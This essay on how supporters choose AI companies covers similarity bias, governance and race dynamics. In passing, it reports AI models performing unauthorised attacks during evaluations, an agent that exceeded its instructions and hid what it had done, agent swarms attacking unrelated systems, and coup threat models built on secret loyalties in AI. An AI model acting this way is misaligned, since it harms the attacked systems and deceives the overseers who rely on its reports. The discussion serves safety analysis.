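The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. It didn't release its next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, until mid-November, and companies have recently held first place for only a few weeks at a time. It also admitted publicly that it had built a model it considered too unreliable to sell. A careless company might have released that model and promised to fix the problems later.

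But a company that cared only about winning might also have cancelled the release. Businesses are unlikely to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides what it has done, and GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. OpenAI cancelled only the release, so it could continue its research. The cancellation is moderate evidence that OpenAI is cautious about products and weaker evidence that it would slow down the development of superintelligence.

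The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of the predecessor before its release. The testers asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but it carried out unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were simulated, and the testers had switched off the filters meant to block such behaviour. OpenAI still released the model. It may reasonably have relied on the filters, but its release standard evidently allowed a model to be worse than earlier ones in one important respect.

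OpenAI had also appointed a well-known critic of the industry's approach to risk. In September Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea behind Responsible Scaling Policies, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he joined the company's board too, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a non-voting observer there. He also joined the safety and security committee that Kolter chairs, which, according to Fortune (2025), can stop OpenAI from releasing a model the committee considers unsafe.

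Christiano had worked at OpenAI before and has a reputation to lose, so his joining the board suggests that he thought he could do some good there. It doesn't show that he trusts OpenAI's leaders, since he might have joined because he distrusts them. As with Karnofsky's seat on the same board, outsiders may never learn whether he changed any decisions. The Future of Life Institute had recommended in July that OpenAI stop letting its executives overrule a separate internal group that advises on safety.

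A company's treatment of its safety staff can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a frontier company dismissed some safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and the researchers denied breaking them. Outsiders couldn't decide who was right without seeing what the researchers had shared. A careful company has to protect its secrets, partly because a rival or a hostile state could use them to build the same dangerous systems, but a careless company might use the same rules to get rid of awkward employees. Either way, the public would see an accusation of misconduct, a denial and very few documents, much as it did when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman.

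Dismissals like these would also make a company harder to judge. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's leaders comes from current and former employees, including Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo. Staff who worried about losing their jobs would probably say less to outsiders, even if the company had good reasons for the dismissals.

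## Why do people overrate leaders like themselves?

Outsiders have little reliable evidence about how an AI leader would behave, so they may judge the leader by whether he or she seems like one of them. This can lead to similarity bias, which means rating a person's ability or character higher than the evidence warrants because the person resembles the rater. This bias may be one reason for the overconfidence about the "good guys" that Karnofsky predicted on Cold Takes.

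Researchers have studied three effects that can contribute to this bias. People like and trust those who resemble them, prefer to work with them, and forgive their own leaders for behaviour they would condemn in others. These tendencies are not always mistaken, because the similar person may be the better choice. Only some of the studies can show whether the preference was justified.

### Liking and trust

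*Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008) combined 460 results from 313 laboratory and field studies. The correlation between how similar two people were and how much one liked the other was 0.47. By the formula used earlier for job interviews, someone who meets two random strangers will prefer the more similar one about 66% of the time. Similarity is therefore a slightly better predictor of liking than a structured interview is of job performance.

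In existing relationships, however, Montoya and colleagues found no significant link between liking and actual similarity, but people still liked those they believed were similar to them. Someone who has followed a leader for years may likewise be responding to values they only imagine they share.

People can also come to see someone as more like themselves because that person treated them well. Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) had participants play an economic game with partners who proved trustworthy or untrustworthy. Participants felt closer to the trustworthy partners and came to see those partners' faces as more like their own. For the same reason, safety researchers might come to see a company that has been generous to them as one of their own.

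In 2002, the psychologist Lisa DeBruine tested trust by having students at McMaster University play a game for money with partners they saw only in photographs. A computer had blended some of the faces with the student's own. McMaster Daily News' *Facing the truth* reports that players trusted the partners who resembled them more than two-thirds of the time, and unfamiliar faces only half the time. A control group of 24 students, who didn't resemble any of the faces, saw the same photographs and showed no such difference. Blending in celebrities' faces didn't have the same effect, so familiarity alone couldn't explain the result.

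Although players gave extra trust to partners who looked like them, DeBruine found that they were no less likely to betray those partners. The experiment was small and had low stakes, and people don't choose an AI company by its chief executive's face. But it shows that people can trust someone more because of a resemblance that is not evidence of honesty.

### Choosing colleagues and partners

In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) studied how elite American banks, law firms and consultancies hire graduates. She interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry, and spent nine months in one firm's recruiting department. She found that employers often judged candidates by their similarity to existing staff. More than half of the evaluators said that "fit" was the most important criterion in an interview, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. By fit they mostly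 meant shared leisure interests, background and manner.

Many evaluators measured fit by comparing candidates with themselves. One lawyer said, "that's all you have to go on". About four-fifths used some version of the airplane test, asking whether they would enjoy being stranded at an airport with the candidate. Rivera also showed invented CVs to evaluators, including one for Blake, who rowed and played lacrosse and squash. A law firm's hiring manager rejected him because the staff there were "more rough and tumble", while a manager at an investment bank chose him partly because he played lacrosse.

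Evaluators also found it easier to understand and value the qualifications of people who resembled them, and were more willing to argue for those people in committee. The firms had some practical reasons to prefer similar people, since staff worked long hours together and managers thought such hires would stay longer. Rivera didn't test whether the people the firms hired did worse than those they turned down.

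She notes that cultural similarity tends to matter more when candidates' qualifications are close, as they were at these firms. Backers choosing among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind face a similar situation, because the Future of Life Institute gave the three fairly similar scores. Resemblance may therefore influence their choice most when the other evidence doesn't clearly favor one company.

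*The cost of friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016) examines the results of choosing similar partners among venture capitalists, who often invest jointly in young companies. Investors with the same ethnic, educational or career background were more likely to invest together, and their joint investments were less likely to succeed. The effect was strongest for the youngest companies. Gompers and colleagues attribute it mostly to poor decisions the investors made after investing.

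These investors resembled one another, not the founders they backed, so the finding is more relevant to how a group of supporters or directors oversees a company than to how they choose it. One plausible explanation is that like-minded people challenge each other too little. If so, an AI company whose directors, donors and senior staff all came from the same circle might be slow to correct its mistakes, even if they had been right to found it.

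### Forgiving one's own leaders

*A Double Standard When Group Members Behave Badly* (Abrams, Randsley de Moura and Travaglino, 2013) reports five experiments with 623 people. In the first, 86 students named the football team they supported and its main rival. They then read about a close match in which a captain or an ordinary player from one of the two teams argued furiously with the referee and was offensive to opponents. The students rated how friendly, likeable, warm and approachable this person was, from 1 to 7. The second experiment used university netball teams.

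| Who broke the rules | Average rating in football (86 students) | Average rating in netball (81 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Captain of the student's own team | 4.24 | 4.68 |
| Player on the student's own team | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Captain of the rival team | 2.61 | 2.35 |

The students were much harder on their own team's players and on the rival captain than on their own captain, so loyalty to the team or respect for captains alone doesn't explain their leniency. People also didn't think a captain ought to behave this way. In a preliminary survey, they rated the idea that he was just doing his duty an average of 1.16 out of 5.

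The double standard appeared even in groups with no history. In the third experiment, the researchers told 75 people in India, at random, that they were either "inductive" or "deductive" thinkers. Each participant then read an online chat in which either a randomly appointed leader or an ordinary member cheated on a logic puzzle by looking up the answer. Participants were again more lenient towards a leader from their own group.

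The statistical evidence from any one experiment is modest. In the first two, the p-values for the predicted interaction between group and role were close to the usual 0.05 threshold (0.039 and 0.051), so the repeated pattern is more convincing than either result alone. The ratings in the table measure how warm people found the offender, which isn't quite the same as how seriously they took the offence.

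In the fifth experiment, people excused their leader only if the leader seemed to be acting for the group. But *Bribery, Blackmail, and the Double Standard for Leader Transgression* (Randsley de Moura) reports two experiments in which people were lenient whether or not the act served the group. This leniency has some limit, since *A step too far?* (Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues, 2014) found that a leader's racism inhibited it.

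An AI company's leader can usually meet the condition from the fifth experiment. If the group's purpose is to keep a careful company at the frontier, almost anything that helps the company compete seems to serve that purpose, including weaker promises, faster releases and money from investors the group dislikes. Supporters who would see these as warning signs at another company may see them as necessary at their own.

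Belonging to the same group can also make people judge each other more harshly. Earlier research describes a "black sheep effect", in which people condemn a misbehaving member of their own group more strongly than an outsider who does the same thing. Some of Anthropic's fiercest critics come from the movement that helped create it, and they may hold it to a higher standard than OpenAI or Meta. People are more likely to be lenient if they still regard the person as their leader.

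### A high opinion of oneself

People who judge others by comparison with themselves may have an inflated view of themselves. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked people online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, using a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated themselves 6.10 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.30. For honesty, the ratings were 5.93 and 4.44.

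Part of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others is reasonable. People know less about others than about themselves, so a cautious person will rate the average person nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay therefore estimated how highly people would have rated themselves if their opinions of themselves and of others had been consistent. In the main analysis of 270 people, virtually everyone rated their own moral qualities higher than the estimate. The excess was larger for morality than for ability or sociability.

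If people overrate their own honesty and treat resemblance to themselves as a sign of honesty, they will also overrate leaders who resemble them. Tappin and McKay didn't test whether people treat resemblance this way, but if they do, it would explain why supporters of rival leaders can all be sincere. A leader's confidence in their own morality is little help in deciding whom to trust, because studies have produced mixed results on whether people who feel morally superior behave any better. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* describes one study in which such feelings had no relation to trustworthiness and others in which people who were made to feel superior then behaved more morally.

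### Ties between safety advocates and AI companies

Many people who worry about AI have belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Members share a vocabulary that includes "x-risk" (threats to humanity's survival), "timelines" (how soon powerful AI will arrive) and "p(doom)" (the probability that AI leads to catastrophe). A leader who uses these terms easily has probably read the arguments, but a careless person could use them just as easily after a few years in the same circles.

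The personal ties are closest at Anthropic. Its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors, and Carlsmith moved there from Open Philanthropy. The first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, included Christiano and Zach Robinson, who then ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of effective altruism. Anthropic's leaders keep some distance from the effective altruist label, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with it.

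OpenAI has had such ties too, through Karnofsky, Christiano and Helen Toner. Other groups have their own favourites. Someone who thinks caution is the main obstacle to progress may feel comfortable with a founder who says so, and an official who sees AI as a contest with China may trust an executive who talks about American leadership.

Effective altruists joke about this habit. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that they have often seen Anthropic as "our lab". It proposes that worried staff leave to found a safer company. Everyone can trust them, it says, because "EAs rarely have disagreements that are very strong". The new company would have a nonprofit board with the power to dismiss the chief executive, much like OpenAI's. The joke depends on readers recognising the attitude, though it doesn't show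 how common the attitude is.

Financial and personal ties can influence judgment without any similarity bias. A person may praise a company because they own shares in it, because their spouse works there or because they would lose friends by criticising it. They may also know the company well and praise it because it deserves it. Any of these reasons can produce the same favourable opinion, so an outsider can't tell the reason from the opinion alone.

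No study has measured similarity bias in people's choices between AI companies. Evidence from students, sports fans, recruiters and investors makes the bias likely but doesn't show how large it is.

To illustrate how this bias could affect choices, suppose a supporter compares two companies with the accuracy of a structured interview and, without bias, chooses the better one 64% of the time. Now suppose they give the more familiar company a bonus of one standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between companies), a figure invented for this example. They would then choose the familiar company 87% of the time when it is better and 65% of the time when it is worse. Without the bonus, they would choose it 36% of the time when it is worse.

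If the familiar company is equally likely to be better or worse, the supporter's overall accuracy falls only from 64% to 61%. The greater danger is that a whole community gives the bonus to the same company. Independent supporters' mistakes partly cancel out, but a community with a shared bias will send most of its money and talent to the familiar company even if it is the wrong one.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

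Effective altruists have already misjudged one powerful leader from their own community. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sam Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement. MacAskill encouraged him to earn as much as he could and give it away. In 2017 Bankman-Fried started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with other effective altruists. He was a vegan, drove a Toyota Corolla and, like others in the movement, talked in terms of probabilities and expected value.

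About half of Alameda's staff left in early 2018 after a dispute with Sam Bankman-Fried. Tara Mac Aulay, a co-founder who left, later said she had done so partly because of concerns about risk management and business ethics. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that people from Alameda had warned several leaders of the effective altruism movement, including MacAskill, about Bankman-Fried's conduct. The movement continued to work with him. In 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised without pay. The fund soon promised more than $100 million to projects on AI safety and other long-term problems.

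Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing because Alameda had been spending it. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because he also deceived people who had no connection to effective altruism. The venture capital firm Sequoia put more than $200 million into FTX, and a large Canadian pension fund invested too. The movement also had a financial reason to think well of him. But some of its leaders gave too little weight to warnings they had heard from people who had worked with him and shared the leaders' values. They may have taken the dispute for an ordinary quarrel between founders, and may also have been lenient towards a leader who seemed to be taking risks for their cause, as people were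 in the experiments by Abrams and colleagues.

Bankman-Fried may really have shared his supporters' goals. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, testified that he was a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much good they do overall. She said he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. If she was right, his supporters could have been right about his goals but badly wrong about what he would do to achieve them.

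### When is it reasonable to prefer someone similar?

It can be reasonable to prefer a leader who shares your values. If a company builds AI that reliably does what its leaders want, those leaders may have great influence over what happens next. They might decide whether to share power and whether to protect people who disagree with them. Someone who wants a tolerant society has good reason to prefer a tolerant leader, just as a voter has good reason to prefer a candidate who agrees with them. Karnofsky argued partly along these lines that it matters who leads, though he admitted that he couldn't name a government he felt great about trusting not to entrench one group's power.

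This argument is weaker for people whose main fear is misalignment, because a misaligned system won't carry out its developers' wishes, however good they are. Suppose a supporter thinks there is a 30% chance of losing control of AI, whoever builds it. The leader's vision of a good society then matters only in the other 70% of cases. To reduce the 30%, the supporter needs a leader who is careful, honest about bad news and willing to stop. A leader can lack those qualities and still share all of the supporter's hopes for the future.

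The supporter also has to ask which similarities matter. A leader's attitude to outside limits on their own power is directly relevant to how they would use a lead. Their diet, university, friends and vocabulary are mostly irrelevant, though much easier to observe.

Familiarity may also help people predict what someone will do. *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* (Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers American investments between 2000 and 2020, a third of which involved a founder and an investor from the same university. Investors were about 10% more likely to choose a company if they had attended the same university as a founder, and those investments were 18% larger. The companies with this connection were also 2.6 percentage points more likely to eventually sell shares to the public, when the average for all companies was about 6%. Favouritism alone should have led to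 worse results.

Garfinkel and colleagues think these investors had better information. The preference was strongest when the founder had attended a less prestigious university, which gave less public evidence of ability, and when the investor and founder had been students at the same time. The companies did about as well if the connected investor later left the firm, which suggests that investors had chosen better companies rather than given them more help afterwards.

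This study is closer to a backer's decision than the one by Gompers and colleagues, because it compares investors with the founders they chose. It supports the view that someone who has worked or lived with an AI company's leaders can know something useful that isn't public. It gives less reason to think this of a stranger who shares only the movement's label with them. Like job interviewers, investors can learn from many past choices, which backers of AI companies can't. A successful share sale shows that a company made money, not that its founder kept promises when doing so was expensive.

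### Every group can reason this way

Even a well-founded preference for similar leaders causes a problem if everyone acts on it. Each group can argue that it should help its own leader get ahead because that leader has better values. If every group helps its own leader, the resulting race endangers them all.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much each group's view of the other matters. Two equally strong groups each support a company, and each values a future shaped by its own company's leader at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. If neither group hurries, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and each leader has an even chance of winning. If one hurries, the risk is 20% and its leader has a 90% chance of winning. If both hurry, the risk is 30% and the chances are even again. The table shows how one group rates each outcome, depending on how highly it values a future shaped by the other leader.

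| What happens | Value if the other leader's future is worth 80 | Value if the other leader's future is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group hurries | 81 | 67.5 |
| Only this group hurries | 78.4 | 76 |
| Only the other group hurries | 65.6 | 44 |
| Both groups hurry | 63 | 52.5 |

Each group does better by holding back if the figure is 80 and by hurrying if it is 50, whatever the other group does. The switch comes at about 73. If the true figure is 80 but both groups believe it is 50, they will race and end up with 63 instead of 81, even though each acts sensibly given its beliefs. A moderate bias on both sides can therefore start a race that neither group would want if it saw the other accurately.

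The same thing happens in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where enmity measures how much a company minds a rival's success. Underrating the rival in this way has the same effect as raising enmity from 0.2 to 0.5. If the leader is ahead by 0.1, its safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

If the other leader would in fact produce a much worse future, so that 50 is the right figure, there is no bias to correct. But both groups would still be better off if neither hurried (67.5 rather than 52.5). Neither can achieve this by holding back alone, so they need a common rule or some other way for each group to be sure that the other will also hold back.

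Supporters can rightly reply that an argument isn't wrong just because the wrong people also use it, and it would be a mistake to conclude that all AI companies are equally careful. But "our leader has good values" can be true and still be a poor reason for anyone outside the group to stop competing, because outsiders can't tell from the claim itself whether it is true. An honest accountant and a fraudulent one will both tell clients that they are honest, so a client can't use that claim to choose between them.

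One group of supporters might also differ from the others in what it would give up. Supporters who would accept a common rule even if it meant their company losing first place are making a different argument from those who would accept one only while their company is ahead. Rivals have no reason to trust the first group's opinion of its own leader, but they could see this difference.

### Telling good reasons from bias

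Supporters can start by asking whether the same evidence would persuade them if it were about a stranger. For example, if a supporter accepted Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause but would have heard the same reasons from Meta as excuses, they should be able to point to something that justifies the difference. A feeling that Anthropic's staff are good people would not justify it, but the company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms might, because even someone who disliked Anthropic could check the refusal and would have to take it into account.

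People find it hard to imagine themselves without their loyalties, so a better test uses reviewers with no ties to the companies. An organiser would list each company's important decisions, remove the names and ask these reviewers to rate how careful each decision was. People who do have ties would then rate the same decisions with the names attached. If they rate their favourite company's decisions well above the reviewers' ratings, but rate other companies' decisions about the same as the reviewers did, similarity bias is one likely explanation.

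The main practical difficulty is that informed reviewers would recognise many of the decisions. For example, only one frontier company has fought the Pentagon in court over being called a supply-chain risk. The organiser could present decisions separately, change minor details or recruit reviewers who don't follow the industry, but those reviewers might miss why a technical decision mattered.

Researchers could also run an experiment like the one with football captains. They would describe the same decision to everyone, but tell half of the participants that Anthropic made it and half that OpenAI did. If people from the safety movement were more forgiving when they saw Anthropic's name, and other people weren't, this would be the first direct measurement of the double standard in this field. It wouldn't prove that the people from the safety movement were wrong, because a company's past is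 a legitimate reason to interpret its decisions differently.

Forecasts can help separate knowledge from bias. If friends of a company's leaders understand them better than outsiders do, they should be better at predicting what the leaders will do. Suppose a friend of Anthropic's leaders gives a 90% chance that the company will extend its six-week delay in January, and an outsider gives 60%. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Anthropic extends the delay, the friend scores 0.01 and the outsider 0.16; if it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.36.

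One forecast would prove very little. If friends predicted several dozen of the company's decisions better than outsiders did, that would show their familiarity was useful. If they repeatedly expected more restraint than the company showed, that would mean they were overrating it.

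## What limits the harm if the choice was wrong?

Supporters who test themselves for bias can still back the wrong company. The damage then depends on what its leaders can do once the company is ahead, and on whether anyone can stop them. Most backers fear that a careless winner will lose control of its AI. But a winner could also keep control and use its AI to take power, and some measures against losing control make this second danger worse.

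### If the favoured company seizes power

Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could do this work instead, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy. They describe three routes:

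- A political or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The leaders of an AI company build secret loyalties into systems that other people use. For example, military robots could pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
- A few people in a company or government keep the most powerful AI for themselves. They use its superhuman ability to design weapons, plan, persuade and hack until nobody can resist them.

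The second and third routes are open to the leaders of a frontier company and to anyone who captures it, such as a faction of its staff or a government that takes it over.

Good alignment doesn't remove this danger, because an aligned system does what its developers intend, and they may intend a coup. Reliable obedience makes the system more useful to them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. Developers can train a system to refuse such orders, but whoever controls the training can also make a copy that doesn't refuse.

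People who fear only misalignment also have a reason to worry about coups. In an online discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, one commenter argued that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use humans to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have made it much easier for the AI to take over.

The third route is a problem for anyone who backs a company to give it a long lead. While one company is months ahead, its leaders alone have access to the most capable AI in the world. They could use those months for safety research, as Plan C calls for, or to gain power. The draft roadmap for Plan C discusses secret loyalties and world takeover as possible ways to deal with rivals.

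Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their most capable systems with several other parties, and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. A company could do some of this without giving up its lead in development. It could let legislators, courts and outside researchers use its best model while keeping the methods for building the next one secret. But rivals might gain access to the model and train their own on its answers, so the lead would probably shrink.

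They also recommend that companies write rules against this kind of misuse and audit their systems for secret loyalties. These measures could restrain a rogue employee, but they are much weaker against a chief executive who can rewrite the rules and choose the auditors, unless someone else can overrule the executive.

### Who can overrule a company's leaders?

At Anthropic, that task falls partly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would own no shares in the company and would choose a growing number of its directors, including a majority within four years. The trustees have since used this power, for example to appoint the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

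But under the terms announced in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic didn't say how large a majority that would take. Only the company and certain long-standing shareholders could enforce the Trust's terms, so donors and customers couldn't. The Trust isn't publicly known to have removed a director or overruled Amodei, so outsiders can't tell how it would behave in a serious dispute.

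At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have some power to enforce the foundation's duties. They attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. On safety and security, the company's directors must put the foundation's mission ahead of shareholders' profits, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so they were largely overseeing themselves.

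The only severe public test of a board's power over an AI company's chief executive came in 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. It had the legal power to do so, but the staff's threat to leave brought him back. That power therefore depends on people the board doesn't control. As AI takes over more of a company's work, a threat by staff to leave will carry less weight. It would then be harder for them to bring back a leader the board had dismissed, but also harder to stop a dangerous leader the board had failed to dismiss.

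Neither the Trust nor the foundation is well placed to discover a secret loyalty. Their members would need experts who could inspect how a model had been trained, and those experts would need access that the company's leaders couldn't withdraw.

### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, which could make it matter less whether OpenAI itself wins. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details left to agreements in each case.

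In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a promise would be extremely valuable, because the leader can be as careful as it likes if the runner-up would rather help than compete. A backer who chose the wrong company would also lose much less, if that company kept the promise.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing and help a rival still stands. OpenAI doesn't act as though it does, since it kept competing when Anthropic took the lead in November 2026. OpenAI could say that Anthropic isn't close enough to the goal or careful enough, because the Charter leaves both judgments to OpenAI. Outsiders have no obvious way to force it to help.

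Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 that OpenAI's directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic during the 2023 crisis, but that the idea failed because of practical obstacles. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before resigning, gives OpenAI partial credit for the promise but says it seemed mostly unrealistic.

### Support with conditions

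Supporters can also limit the harm without relying on the company's own structure, by writing down in advance what would make them withdraw. This can matter as much as choosing well. In the earlier example, a supporter who is right 56% of the time reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.012 percentage points, before subtracting the harm from speed. If written conditions gave this supporter a 50% chance of noticing a wrong choice early enough to undo its effect on who leads, the reduction would rise to 0.034 points, compared with 0.028 points if they instead chose as accurately as a structured interview.

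The conditions will sometimes give a false alarm. If they also lead the supporter to abandon a good company 20% of the time, the gain falls to 0.023 points, still almost twice the original figure. Leaving doesn't undo any acceleration of the field that has already happened.

Saunders offers eight principles that could help a supporter write such conditions. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad, because it helps you win and you think the world is better off if you win than if someone else does. This definition covers most people who back a company for the sake of safety, even if their help doesn't make its rivals speed up.

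Two of the principles concern decisions that could lead to disaster. People making such decisions should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can get, including the views of people with no money or power at stake. They should also have overwhelming evidence that the benefits to others outweigh the risks. Saunders thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the risks wouldn't justify such a decision, but benefits ten times as large might.

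Few backers could expect to do ten times as much good as harm. If a right choice does as much good as a wrong one does harm, a backer who is right 56% of the time expects to do only 1.3 times as much good as harm. To reach ten times, a backer would have to be right 91% of the time, even if their support didn't speed up AI at all.

Four more principles apply to the race itself:

- Write down the conditions for leaving the race and a plan for doing so.
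- Keep checking how close the competitors really are.
- Estimate how much worse it would be if a rival won, and weigh that against the danger of racing.
- Make a serious attempt at alternatives, such as negotiation, even if they seem unlikely to work.

Saunders thinks a company that meets its exit conditions could stay open but stop making its models more capable, and work on products and reliability instead. One condition is a lead so large that the company no longer needs to hurry. Another is a change in the company or its rivals that makes the company's victory less desirable. He also warns against assuming that a close competitor will overtake the leader, since it may have got close mostly by copying.

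Saunders's last two principles, both about power, are that people shouldn't give it to anyone who can't be held accountable, and should notice when they can no longer uphold their own principles. His example is Leo Szilárd, one of the physicists who first urged the American government to consider an atomic bomb. In 1945 Szilárd petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb. The petition never reached Truman, and the general in charge of the project looked for evidence of wrongdoing by Szilárd. The scientists who helped start the project had almost no say in how the bomb was used.

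A condition for leaving is useful if outsiders can check it and supporters would find it hard to explain away later. For example, a supporter might decide in advance to leave if the company refused independent evaluators or opposed a law that would bind its rivals equally. Someone who decided in 2023 to leave if Anthropic dropped its promise to pause would have had to decide in February 2026 whether to follow through.

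How much supporters can influence a company by leaving depends on what they provide. Donors can withhold the next payment but can't recover the last one, and leaving may make the company more dependent on investors who care less about safety. OpenAI turned to Microsoft after Elon Musk stopped paying. Shareholders who sell on the market merely pass their shares to someone else. Employees have more power if they act together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

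Supporters also need people inside to tell them when a condition has been met. Saunders describes an early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that didn't say whether the company would release a model rated "Critical", the highest level of danger. A senior executive asked whether the company might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release such models unless OpenAI first reduced the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. The chief executive could still overrule the internal group that advised on safety.

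When Saunders left, OpenAI asked him to sign a non-criticism agreement like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting member of the safety group and then pressured that person to stay silent, so neither the public nor the government would have learned of the dispute. OpenAI abandoned the practice only after it became public. California's SB 53 now protects some employees of frontier companies who report catastrophic risks, and a court can enforce that protection whatever the company promises.

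### Measures that need no favourite

Supporters can also reduce the risk without deciding which company deserves to win, by funding safety research that every company can use. This requires no prior agreement from anyone. In Gan's model, the companies offset part of the benefit by racing faster, but most of it remains. However, research that makes AI more obedient does little to prevent a coup, so a donor worried about both dangers might prefer to fund research on detecting secret loyalties.

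Audits and limits on development need more cooperation. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, and other companies then pause similar work. The scheme has four versions. In the weakest, public pressure is the only incentive to pause. In the next, companies agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they share one auditor and all pause if any company's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pauses.

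In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the number of signatories above 1,200 and described a growing belief that no company could risk slowing down alone.

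The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed the letter. Critics called it naive about China and an attempt at regulatory capture, and asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The last objection is fair to a company that could safely slow down alone, but less fair to one whose rivals would carry on. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves less than a third of what the same limit on every company would.

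*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. First, frontier companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Amodei compares to regulators placing supervisors inside some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

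Amodei gave two reasons for the change: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

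His proposals since June differ from the one agreement that companies have signed:

| Proposal, 2026 | What companies would do | What could happen if they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Undergo outside tests, publish risk reports and report serious incidents | The government could block a risky model |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Admit evaluators, then agree on limits to the speed of progress | Nothing, unless governments acted |
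| White House Accord, 29 September | Set up internal controls, an outside audit and a board committee | Nothing in the agreement |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Assess risks, undergo tests and audits, admit evaluators, and accept limits on self-improvement and overall speed | Whatever penalties Congress chose |

Under the June framework, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a company would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal system at least as strict. Its leaked draft bill would have overridden some state laws, but in November Amodei again wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing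 the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also said a company shouldn't escape liability for harm merely because it had obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft bill, strongly agreed with Amodei on both points.

### An agreement without penalties

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of its steps in some form. According to the agreement, it may eventually make sense to turn those steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start". Trump's adviser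 David Sacks treated the companies' acceptance of responsibility as an achievement in itself.

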